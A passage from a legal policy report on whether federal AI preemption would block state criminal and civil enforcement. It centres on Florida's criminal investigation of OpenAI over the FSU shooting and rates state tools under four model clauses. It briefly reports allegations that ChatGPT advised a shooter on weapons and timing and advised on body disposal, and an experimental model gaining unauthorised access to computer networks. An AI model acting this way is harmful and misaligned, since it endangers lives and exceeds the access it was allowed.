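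The federal government might also find an AI suit harder to win than the CFTC's suit against Arizona. The CFTC could point to its exclusive jurisdiction and the exchanges it licenses. A federal ban only on state regulation of AI development, with no federal regulator, would give the Justice Department a federal law to defend, as it had when it sued Arizona over immigration, but no agency whose daily work the state was disrupting.

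Congress could make the outcome depend less on the Justice Department. It could expressly authorise developers to seek injunctions against pending state prosecutions. That would satisfy the Anti-Injunction Act, but Congress would need to be just as clear that it meant to override *Younger*. It could also let defendants remove AI prosecutions to federal court. If it wanted to protect state prosecutors, it could bar federal suits to stop state criminal cases and leave preemption to the state courts, subject to Supreme Court review.

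A prosecutor who expects a federal suit should collect the company's test records and internal messages before filing charges, since an order like the one in the Arizona case could block subpoenas as well as the trial. But waiting to file gives the company time to sue first and get a federal judge to consider the merits before any prosecution is pending.

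## A worked case: Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder and attempted murder. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI because Ikner had asked its chatbot, ChatGPT, questions before the attack. Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI, but it has issued subpoenas and named the legal rule it may use, which is enough to test a possible charge against the four specimen clauses.

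### The allegations and OpenAI's reply

The Florida Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) that prosecutors had opened the investigation after reviewing Ikner's chat logs. The office relies on Florida's law on principals, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a person in committing a crime may be as guilty as that person. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

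Florida's attorney general said at a press conference that ChatGPT had advised Ikner on which gun and ammunition to use and when more people would be on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's civil suit against OpenAI alleges that Ikner also asked how many people he would need to kill to become notorious, and that ChatGPT explained how to operate the handgun minutes before the shooting. Some of the quoted chats come from a separate suit by a victim's widow.

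OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources online and did not encourage anything illegal. She said the company gave information about the suspect's account to law enforcement after the shooting and was still cooperating (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*).

The subpoenas ask for OpenAI's policies and "internal training materials" from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also ask for organisation charts and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting.

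### Where the matter stands

Rohrer (2026) reported in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* that the criminal investigation was still under way in September. The entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology regulation tracker, *Florida Attorney General's Office of Statewide Prosecution Criminal Investigation into OpenAI* (2026), lists no event after the April announcement. Ikner's trial has been postponed from October to June 2027, according to Chaney (2026) in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

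The civil case has moved faster. On June 1 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under its consumer protection statute and common law. OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, arguing that the state's references to a federal children's privacy law raised a federal question, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the federal court sent the suit back, finding that complete preemption did not apply, according to *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). Complete preemption is a rare doctrine that treats a state claim as federal when deciding which court hears it. OpenAI can still plead ordinary preemption as a defence in state court.

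On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction in that case. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT.

The federal government does not appear to have intervened in either matter. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the January memo on the unit that challenges state AI laws, quotes the President's view that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", but that view alone cannot displace Florida's murder law.

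### Whether the offence is generally applicable

Florida's law on principals covers getaway drivers and software companies alike, and its murder statute applies to everyone. Legislators wrote neither with AI in mind. A charge under them would therefore survive preemption whether a judge looked at the statutes' wording or the legislature's purpose, and it would also meet the majority test from the pension cases.

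In September Uthmeier proposed a new, AI-specific offence that would punish corporations when their chatbots engage in crimes, on the ground that companies must answer for how the technology is "designed, controlled and used" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). It could not apply to the 2025 shooting, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. OpenAI might cite the proposal as an admission that existing law does not cover what it did. The argument would carry little weight in court, since legislatures often create new crimes that overlap with old ones, but Uthmeier himself has said that the investigation is entering "uncharted territory".

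### What the charge would punish

The answer depends on which homicide offence Florida chooses. To convict a helper as a principal, Florida prosecutors must show that the helper consciously intended the crime to take place. Uthmeier has described a less culpable state of mind, saying he would hold people accountable if they knew that such events "might take place" and still let the business operate. That sounds more like manslaughter by culpable negligence, which in Florida means roughly a reckless disregard for human life.

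A principal charge would focus on what ChatGPT told Ikner and whether anyone at OpenAI meant to help him. A manslaughter charge would focus on what the company should have done, and therefore on its safeguards. Uthmeier has said his office will look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". OpenAI has its best preemption argument on who designed what, because that question is about development.

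### Whether a homicide charge can regulate model development

If prosecutors argued that OpenAI should have trained ChatGPT to refuse Ikner's questions, or to recognize that they were leading toward violence, jurors would have to decide how a careful developer trains a model. Other companies would treat the verdict as a rule. If Congress had banned state regulation of AI development, OpenAI could argue that Florida was using a murder trial to do what it could not do by statute, much as California had tried to use a sales ban to control slaughterhouses in *National Meat Association v. Harris*.

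Florida's other actions would help OpenAI make this argument. The civil complaint treats ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users as a dangerous design feature and alleges that Altman personally directed the product's "design, development, safety policies, and deployment". The injunction Uthmeier wants would regulate development directly, even though it rests on a general consumer law. A judge who followed Justice Breyer's dissent in *Kansas v. Garcia* and looked at the state's case as well as its statute could conclude that Uthmeier was pursuing the same aim in the civil and criminal cases.

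Florida's best reply is that OpenAI could have avoided the charge without changing how it built the model. The slaughterhouses in *National Meat* had no such choice. An AI company can monitor accounts, block answers with a separate filter, ban users and call the police while the public is using the product. OpenAI has taken some of these steps in another case. Michigan Public reports that its systems flagged the account of a person later accused of killing eight people in British Columbia in February 2026, and that the company banned the account months before the attack. Employees considered alerting the police, but the company decided against it. Those were decisions about running a service, and most of Florida's subpoenas concern such decisions.

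The state can also argue that homicide law doesn't dictate how to train a model. A company could build a model badly and commit no crime if nobody died, or if nobody at the company knew of the danger. The workplace-death rulings treated a conviction's effect on employers' methods as incidental.

This reply should succeed against most versions of a development ban if the charge rests on how OpenAI ran ChatGPT. It is much weaker if prosecutors can prove only a failure in training. Some evidence will concern both development and deployment. The Great American AI Act draft treats a decision to release a model despite a known weakness as development and a decision to keep offering it after reports of harm as deployment, and the same memo might record both decisions.

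Florida could reduce the risk by charging only the company's failure to act on what it knew, and using design documents solely to prove that knowledge. The judge could then instruct jurors not to convict merely because another training method would have been safer. If the state cannot prove its case under that instruction, OpenAI is probably right that the prosecution is in substance about development.

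### The result under each specimen clause

The ban on AI-specific laws would not block a murder or manslaughter charge, because it preserves generally applicable laws. OpenAI could still argue that a general law becomes AI regulation when a state uses it to judge safeguards, but the exception depends on the kind of law, and homicide law is clearly general. The ban would preempt Uthmeier's proposed chatbot crime because that law would be specific to AI.

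Under the ban with a criminal exception, the charge would be safer still, because it would fall under both exceptions. The proposed chatbot crime would also survive, including the part aimed at design. The injunction in the civil case could rely only on the exception for general laws.

The dispute over safeguards matters most under the development-only ban. A charge about ignored warnings or unreported threats would survive because it regulates deployment and use. A charge about training would be at serious risk of preemption, because the specimen has no exception for general laws. The bill it resembles does have one, so Florida would have a better chance under section 121. The proposed chatbot crime would probably survive where it covers how companies control and use chatbots, but be preempted where it covers how they design them.

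The exclusive-authority clause is the greatest threat to Florida's case. OpenAI would argue that the federal agency alone decides whether a chatbot's safeguards are good enough. The state would rely on *Silkwood*, the nuclear damages case, and on the presumption against preemption. A principal charge based on proof that an employee knowingly helped a killer would probably survive, since no safety regulator would have authorised that. A negligence charge over safeguards could easily fail, particularly if the agency had reviewed the model.

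Any of these clauses could matter even though the shooting predates them. In *Hamm v. Rock Hill* (1964), the Supreme Court ended pending state trespass cases against people who had sat at segregated lunch counters before the Civil Rights Act gave them a right to be served there. OpenAI could cite that decision if Congress barred states from enforcing a law that Florida was already using. Florida would answer that the Civil Rights Act had made the defendants' conduct lawful, whereas no AI bill gives anyone a right to help someone commit murder. If the ban were temporary, the state could also wait for it to expire, because Florida sets no time limit on prosecuting murder.

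### Whether the subpoenas could survive on their own

Prosecutors can ask for records before they know which charge they will bring. Under the three clauses that restrict only certain state laws, at least one possible charge against OpenAI would survive, so a court would have little reason to block the whole inquiry. It might narrow a demand for records relevant only to a charge based on how OpenAI trained its models.

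The phrase "internal training materials" in Florida's subpoenas could cause trouble if Congress banned state regulation of AI development. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) describes the subpoenas as covering OpenAI's policies on training its language model. But the attorney general lists the phrase beside company policies on threats and police cooperation, so it more naturally means materials for training staff. Under such a ban, Florida would do well to state that meaning expressly.

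Alabama's inquiry is more exposed to preemption. In August its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over an experimental model that gained unauthorised access to several computer networks (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). How a company supervises an experimental model is close to the core of AI development, although Alabama could answer that breaking into computers is an ordinary crime.

Under an exclusive-authority clause, the subpoenas might be easier to challenge than the charge, the reverse of the usual order. Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution issued them itself, as Florida prosecutors can do without a grand jury. OpenAI would compare them to the New York subpoenas that stayed blocked in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* and argue that Florida's demand for its safety policies is the same kind of supervision. Florida would answer that it is investigating a specific killing and that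 an AI statute might contain nothing like the National Bank Act's ban on state inspection. If a court sided with OpenAI, the state could try a search warrant or a grand jury. It might also obtain some of the same records through its civil suit, if that suit survived.

### Obstacles that would exist without preemption

Even if Congress never passes a preemption law, Florida will find it hard to convict OpenAI. The main difficulty, which Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out, is finding a human being with a guilty mind. The published accounts do not show that any employee saw Ikner's questions before the shooting. The flagged account in British Columbia is better evidence of what OpenAI staff could notice, but those events came later and cannot prove what anyone knew in April 2025. A case over a more recent death would be stronger on this point. One possibility is the 2026 killing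 of two graduate students at the University of South Florida, in which the state's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave advice on disposing of bodies.

Causation is a separate problem, and its importance depends on the charge. If OpenAI were charged as a principal, deliberate help would be enough, even if the crime would have happened without it. For manslaughter, the state would have to connect the company's carelessness to the deaths, and OpenAI would argue that Ikner chose to kill and could have found the same facts elsewhere. Investigators say he used his stepmother's former service weapon, so ChatGPT did not supply the means.

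"There's nothing new about corporations being held liable for criminal conduct," Uthmeier said, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He is right, but courts usually hold a company liable for a crime that one of its employees committed for its benefit. It is much harder to prove a guilty mind by combining what different employees knew, such as one engineer who knew of a weakness in the model and a manager elsewhere who knew of threats from users. Florida demanded lists of employees, which suggests that prosecutors understand this and are looking for individuals.

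OpenAI is also likely to raise a First Amendment defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October the widow suing the company told a federal court that it could not rely on the First Amendment. The most useful precedent for Florida is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI denies any such intent, and an answer about when a student union is busy is far more innocent on its face than a murder manual. Section 230 could also provide a defence if a court decided that the answers merely passed on other people's information.

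Florida's own constitution may prevent Uthmeier's office from bringing the case. It limits its statewide prosecutor to crimes that occur in or affect two or more judicial circuits, and the shooting took place in one. The office could argue that a chatbot with users throughout Florida affects every circuit, but a murder charge concerns particular deaths. The elected state attorney in Tallahassee can prosecute a killing there without meeting that requirement, and so would be the safer choice to file the case.

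## Which state tools would likely survive

Florida may charge OpenAI under a homicide statute that applies to everyone, and its attorney general wants a new crime that would apply only to chatbots. A federal preemption law could treat the two differently. The table below lists the main tools that states use or have proposed against AI harms, with the chance that a charge or suit using each would survive a preemption defence under each specimen clause.

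"Very likely" means a chance above about 85 per cent, "likely" means 60 to 85, "uncertain" means 35 to 60, and "unlikely" means below 35. The ratings are this report's judgement, and the percentages are rough because no court has interpreted any of the clauses. The ratings cover only preemption, and a charge that survives it can still fail for lack of proof or under the First Amendment. Homicide has two rows because its chance of surviving depends largely on whether the state blames the way a company ran its service or the way it trained its model.

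| State tool | Exclusive-authority clause | Ban on AI-specific laws | Ban with a criminal exception | Development-only ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and theft charges against people who use AI | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| Fraud charges against a company that lies about its AI | Likely | Very likely | Very likely | Likely |
| Homicide, endangerment and aiding charges over how a company ran its service | Uncertain | Very likely | Very likely | Likely |
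| The same charges over how a company trained its model | Unlikely | Likely | Very likely | Uncertain |
| Crimes covering AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes | Likely | Likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| Crimes covering voice or likeness imitation and election deepfakes | Uncertain | Uncertain | Very likely | Very likely |
| Crimes aimed at training or releasing models | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
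| Penalties in frontier-safety laws | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| Licensing offences | Uncertain | Likely | Very likely | Likely |
| Attorneys general's civil consumer suits | Uncertain | Likely | Likely | Uncertain |

The ratings in the exclusive-authority column are the least secure, because the Supreme Court may soon take up the Kalshi dispute. If the justices agreed with the Sixth Circuit that an exclusive grant of authority identifies the agency in charge but not which state laws are preempted, most ratings in that column would rise one level.

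### Fraud by users and by companies

None of the four clauses would give much protection to someone who clones a voice to defraud a pensioner. New York's scheme-to-defraud law, under which Steve Bannon pleaded guilty, covers anyone who runs a continuing scheme to cheat a group of people, with or without a cloned voice. The derivatives statute best supports the rating, because Congress protected state prosecutions under general fraud laws even though a federal agency has exclusive jurisdiction over the market. The defendant's best argument is that the exclusive-authority clause contains no such protection, but to win he would also have to persuade a judge that punishing deceit amounts to regulating AI systems. Actual legislation might not cover the scammer's software, since the Senate bill that Stan described in September would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities.

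States could make these laws easier to challenge by rewriting them for AI. In September 2026, California updated its civil and criminal laws on impersonation to keep pace with deepfakes, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). If a new provision applied only to AI, a defendant could challenge it under the ban on AI-specific laws. A charge under California's older theft statute would avoid that argument.

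New York's Martin Act is the obvious tool against a company that lies to investors about its AI, and ordinary theft statutes cover lies to customers. The 1996 securities law supports the rating because Congress took away the states' power to vet offerings but kept their power to punish deceit. The strongest objection concerns omissions, as when a company tells customers that it tested a model thoroughly but leaves out that it stopped the tests early. A conviction would in effect set rules for what other developers must disclose about their development work, so the rating under the development-only ban is no higher than "likely". A plain lie, such as an invented test result, would be safer to charge.

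### Deaths and injuries

Florida's investigation of OpenAI is the leading current case. The workplace-death rulings support the ratings because four state supreme courts allowed homicide or assault charges even though federal law regulated the same workplaces. But those courts could rely on a savings clause that preserved liability under "any law", and the exclusive-authority clause has no similar provision.

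The strongest argument against the state comes from the slaughterhouse case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, where a ban on selling certain meat failed because it effectively controlled how slaughterhouses operated. A manslaughter conviction over training choices might likewise control how developers train AI. Under the development-only ban, the outcome would depend on whether a judge thought punishing a death "regulates" the choices that led to it. Under the exclusive-authority clause, the state would also face *Easton v. Iowa*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let a state punish a decision that federal law had put under a regulator's control.

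AI-specific versions of these crimes already exist, and the ratings for general homicide law do not apply to them. Since January 2026, child endangerment in New Hampshire has included using a generative AI platform to encourage a child towards imminent self-harm, violence, drug use or sexually explicit conduct, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026). A ban on AI-specific laws would probably preempt that offence, but New Hampshire could still use its general child-endangerment law if the facts fitted.

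Tennessee lawmakers may have avoided the problem by amending a bill that passed both chambers in April 2026. The original version would have applied to anyone who owned an AI system that advised or encouraged a person to commit suicide. The State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026) describes the amended version only as a felony of "coercive suicide". The bill should count as generally applicable if its final wording covers anyone who coerces another person into suicide, but not if it still refers to AI.

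### Sexual images

The North Dakota Legislative Council counted 46 states that had made AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material a crime by August 2026. Many did so by widening an existing offence. Arkansas extended its child pornography statutes to AI images indistinguishable from a real child and kept the existing penalties, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. Texas created new offences in 2025, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists separate bills on "computer-generated children" and on artificial intimate images.

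These charges usually target the person who made, shared or kept the image. The closest comparison is the Section 230 cases, because that immunity protects websites from liability for other people's content but has never protected the people who created it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 also makes it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes, but after *Kansas v. Garcia* that overlap alone would not preempt the state crimes.

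The best argument against state laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material is that they violate the ban on AI-specific laws. A provision that adds AI images to an old statute is specific to AI, even if the rest of the statute is not. Florida's HB 1159, for example, raised the offence to a second-degree felony where the material is AI-generated, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. A defendant could challenge that increase without challenging the underlying offence. State crimes that cover wholly fictional children are also open to First Amendment challenge. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on such images, although states can still punish them if they are obscene.

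Congress would probably exempt most of these crimes from preemption. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise of 2025 exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, and the federal framework that President Trump's December 2025 order requests would also exempt child-safety laws. With such an exemption, the "likely" in the second column would become "very likely".

### Voices, likenesses and elections

Tennessee's ELVIS Act and Alabama's law on deceptive election media are typical of this group. Under the Alabama law, a first offence is a misdemeanour and a repeat offence can be a felony. Both laws mainly govern what people do with finished software, so a federal law that only barred states from regulating AI development should not affect them.

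The other two "uncertain" ratings reflect the dispute over what makes a law generally applicable. The Trump records case offers the ELVIS Act some support, because two judges upheld a charge under a general statute without any savings clause for state criminal law. But a court that looked at purpose could rule against Tennessee. Senator Blackburn's draft shows that Congress is also interested in voice imitation, and members are unlikely to leave it entirely to the states if they write a federal rule.

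Even without federal AI legislation, a defendant charged under state law over a deepfake of a Senate candidate could invoke the preemption clause in the federal campaign finance act. That defense should usually fail, because a deepfake law falls outside the three subjects that the Federal Election Commission says the clause covers.

### Crimes aimed at training or releasing models

At least one state has made a form of AI training a crime. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 110* (2026) makes it an offence to use an image of a child under 17 to train an AI model to generate child sexual abuse material. The image can be innocent, such as a school photograph, and the text does not require the model to produce anything. The law took effect on August 1, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026).

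Tennessee did not enact such a crime, although *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports that it did. Senate Bill 1493 would at first have made it a felony to knowingly train AI to do certain things, the first of which was to "encourage or otherwise support the act of suicide" (text in PPC Land, 2026). The bill defined training to include developing a large language model, and Engine says it also covered training a system to give emotional support. Legislators then replaced the felony with an order for a study by the state's commission on intergovernmental relations (TACIR). Both chambers passed that version with no votes against it on the first count, and the governor signed it on May 22, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) confirms the change and schedules the final report for January 2027.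 Legislators could bring the felony back after that.

Texas prohibits developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material, but enforces the ban with civil penalties. No state appears to have made it a crime to release a model above a certain size or without a safety test.

The strongest precedent against this whole group is the Supreme Court's decision striking down an Arizona law that made it a crime to work without authorization, because the law punished conduct that Congress had addressed in another way. Slaughterhouse rules and Illinois licences for hazardous-waste workers were also preempted, and both closely resemble a state rule on training. Only the criminal exception would change the result. Even then, survival is rated only "likely", because an exception to the ban might not resolve an implied conflict with the rest of the federal act.

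Louisiana has a better defence against preemption than a state with a general training felony would. Its offence is part of its statute on child sexual abuse material and requires a specific evil intent. The typical defendant would be a person at home adapting a model that a company has already released. The Great American AI Act draft defines development as work done on a model before its deployment, so a prosecutor could argue that this defendant was using the model rather than developing it. A test based on the law's purpose would favour preemption, since the Louisiana Attorney General's Office (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Heather Cloud, as promising that anyone who "knowingly trains AI to create CSAM will be held accountable". If a court held the offence preempted, Louisiana could still prosecute a defendant who had made or kept an abusive image.

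### Penalties in frontier-safety laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Under California's SB 53, which is typical of these laws, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026).

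SB 53's penalty is civil, so the criminal exception would not protect it. The law is also specific to AI, and its subject is close to what a federal agency with exclusive authority would supervise. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) gives a definition of catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, so it is hard to argue that the state and federal rules concern different things.

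California's case is strongest under the development-only ban. It could argue that publishing a document is not model development, and that reporting an accident with a public model concerns deployment. The penalty for a company that breaks its own framework would be the hardest to defend, because the framework governs how the company assesses a model before release. The "uncertain" rating in the table covers all these parts together, and a court could keep some and strike others.

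### Licensing offences

California makes it a crime to practise medicine without a licence, and most states have a similar offence for other professions. A company whose chatbot diagnosed patients could face such a charge. The ban on AI-specific laws should not block the prosecution, because legislators wrote these offences for human impostors. The pension cases support this view, but the courts in those cases favoured laws that govern "conduct generally", and an occupational offence is narrower than a general crime such as larceny.

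The strongest argument against the state comes from Arizona's case against Kalshi, where a federal judge held that the state could not require a federally licensed exchange to hold a state licence too. If a federal agency approved medical chatbots, their operators would make the same argument. It would be weaker if the agency approved only the underlying model and never considered whether it could practise medicine. Under the development-only ban, a company might also argue that it could comply with state law only by retraining the model, but it could instead stop offering diagnoses.

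Newer laws on this subject are easier to preempt. Tennessee's Senate Bill 1580, in force since July 2026, forbids anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system to advertise it as a qualified mental health professional (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). At a hearing, Senator Bo Watson worried that the wording could apply to developers on its own, LexBlog reports. A developer that advertised its system this way would still be marketing it, so the development-only ban should not protect the developer. The ban on AI-specific laws probably would, and Tennessee would then have to use its older laws on unlicensed practice and deceptive advertising.

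### Civil consumer suits

State attorneys general have so far relied mostly on civil cases. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 was investigating OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). California sued the company that November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*).

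California's suit followed a series of cybersecurity incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, regards that as a mistake. Governor Newsom had earlier vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047.

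The allegation that OpenAI misled people should survive most preemption clauses. California's mutual fund cases support this, because the courts let the attorney general sue over deceptive sales even when a judgment would affect documents that federal law controlled. The allegation about testing is much more likely to be preempted, since testing an unreleased model counts as development under almost any definition. Under a ban limited to development, a court could let the first claim proceed and dismiss the second. The criminal exception would help neither claim, so both would depend on the exception for general laws.

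An AI-specific duty does not become general when a state enforces it through a general statute. Connecticut and Washington have passed rules for AI companions that take effect in January 2027, and both states treat a breach as an unfair or deceptive trade practice under ordinary consumer law. But the duties, such as reminding a child every hour that the chatbot is not human, apply only to AI, so a ban on AI-specific laws would preempt them. The attorney general would then have to show that the company's conduct was deceptive without relying on the new rules.

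### Why some charges are safer than others

Charges against users are more likely to survive preemption than charges against developers because the federal proposals mostly concern how companies build and manage AI systems. Prosecuting a user for fraud involves nothing the federal agency would supervise and doesn't change the software, while prosecuting a developer is more likely to lead to a change in the product. Developers, unlike users, could also point to an obvious federal interest in their defense, and the Justice Department might support them.

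States are moving towards targeting the operators of AI tools as well as individual abusers. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, applies to the tools' operators and carries civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026) describes this as a shift away from penalising only the individuals who create or share the images. The shift makes sense as policy because one operator may serve thousands of abusers, but it gives up some of the protection from preemption that a charge against an individual abuser would have.

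Neutral statutes are safer than AI-specific ones under the ban on AI-specific laws and the ban with a criminal exception, because both bans exempt generally applicable laws. They are also safer under the exclusive-authority clause, where a court has to infer what Congress meant and a state can point to its long history of punishing the conduct. But old statutes have gaps. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) reports that a man in Maine used AI to turn photographs of children at a soccer game into sexually explicit images. The police knew who he was but could not charge him under state law.

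A legislature can close a gap like Maine's without mentioning AI. A law against altering a child's photograph into a sexual image "by any means" would cover alterations made with AI, with ordinary editing software or by hand. That wording is safer than "artificial intelligence or other software", because a challenger could argue that "or other software" was added only to make the law look general.

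A criminal penalty does little to protect a state law from preemption unless the federal clause treats criminal penalties differently. California's slaughterhouse ban and Pennsylvania's foreigners' register both carried jail terms, and both were preempted. In the table's two bans on AI-specific laws, the survival rating for crimes aimed at training rises from "unlikely" to "likely" when Congress adds the criminal exception, while the rating for SB 53's civil penalties doesn't change.

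The criminal exception can also save only part of a statute. New Hampshire's child-endangerment law lets parents sue, and lets the attorney general sue after giving the operator 90 days to fix the problem. Under the ban with a criminal exception, the state could keep the law's criminal offense but lose both civil remedies. A legislature that wanted to preserve a mild civil rule would have to turn it into a harsher criminal one. Congress could reasonably dislike that result, even if it wanted to protect ordinary prosecutions.

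### The wording that would change the ratings most

**An express criminal exception** would do the most to preserve state criminal enforcement. A sentence such as "Nothing in this Act limits a state's power to enforce its criminal laws" would raise every criminal tool in the exclusive-authority column to "likely" or better. Referring to "this Act" rather than to one subsection would also weaken the implied conflict argument that the pension statute left open. However, states could then write frontier-safety rules as criminal laws. Congress could prevent that by protecting only generally applicable criminal laws, as the pension statute does, but Louisiana's training offence would then be at risk again unless Congress added a separate exception for crimes against children.

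Congress could take a middle course and exempt AI-specific crimes from preemption only if they require proof of intent. That would save Louisiana's offence but not a crime of accidentally failing to file a safety report. Congress should not apply this condition to homicide, because manslaughter often rests on recklessness and the exemption would then not cover the charge Florida seems most likely to bring against OpenAI.

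**A definition of "generally applicable"** would largely settle the one "uncertain" rating under the ban on AI-specific laws, which is for crimes covering imitation and election deepfakes. It would also prevent some of the conflicting rulings that Bullock expects. A workable definition would be "a law that a person can violate without developing or using artificial intelligence". Laws against fraud, homicide and unlicensed medicine would meet it. The ELVIS Act would too, because an impersonator can violate it with a tape recorder, so its rating would rise to "very likely". SB 53 and the New Hampshire offence would not meet the definition.

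Even with the definition, a developer could argue that a general law becomes AI regulation when the state uses it to judge training choices. Congress could rule out that argument by adding "whatever the facts of the case", and the rating for homicide charges over training would then rise to "very likely" under the same ban. Developers would object, with some reason, that juries in fifty states could then decide how careful training has to be. If Congress agreed, it could instead bar any conviction that depends on a finding about training methods. Either rule would be better than leaving the question to years of litigation.

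**A statement on subpoenas** would not change any rating in the table, but it would determine whether a state could gather evidence for a charge that survives. The federal order against Arizona blocked subpoenas as well as the prosecution, and national banks kept their protection from New York's subpoenas even after the Supreme Court let the state sue them. AI companies would cite both rulings. Recent state demands show how much could be in dispute. New York's June subpoena to OpenAI covered documents on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and "deep-learning models". In September, California subpoenaed the company as part of an inquiry into incidents involving its models, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

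Congress could let states compel any record relevant to an offence or civil claim that the act does not preempt, even if the record concerns model development. Florida could then obtain training records to prove what OpenAI's staff knew, without having to show that it could regulate training. To keep states from using subpoenas to inspect developers, Congress could require a judge or grand jury to approve demands for a developer's internal test results, while allowing state officials to demand other relevant records on their own authority.
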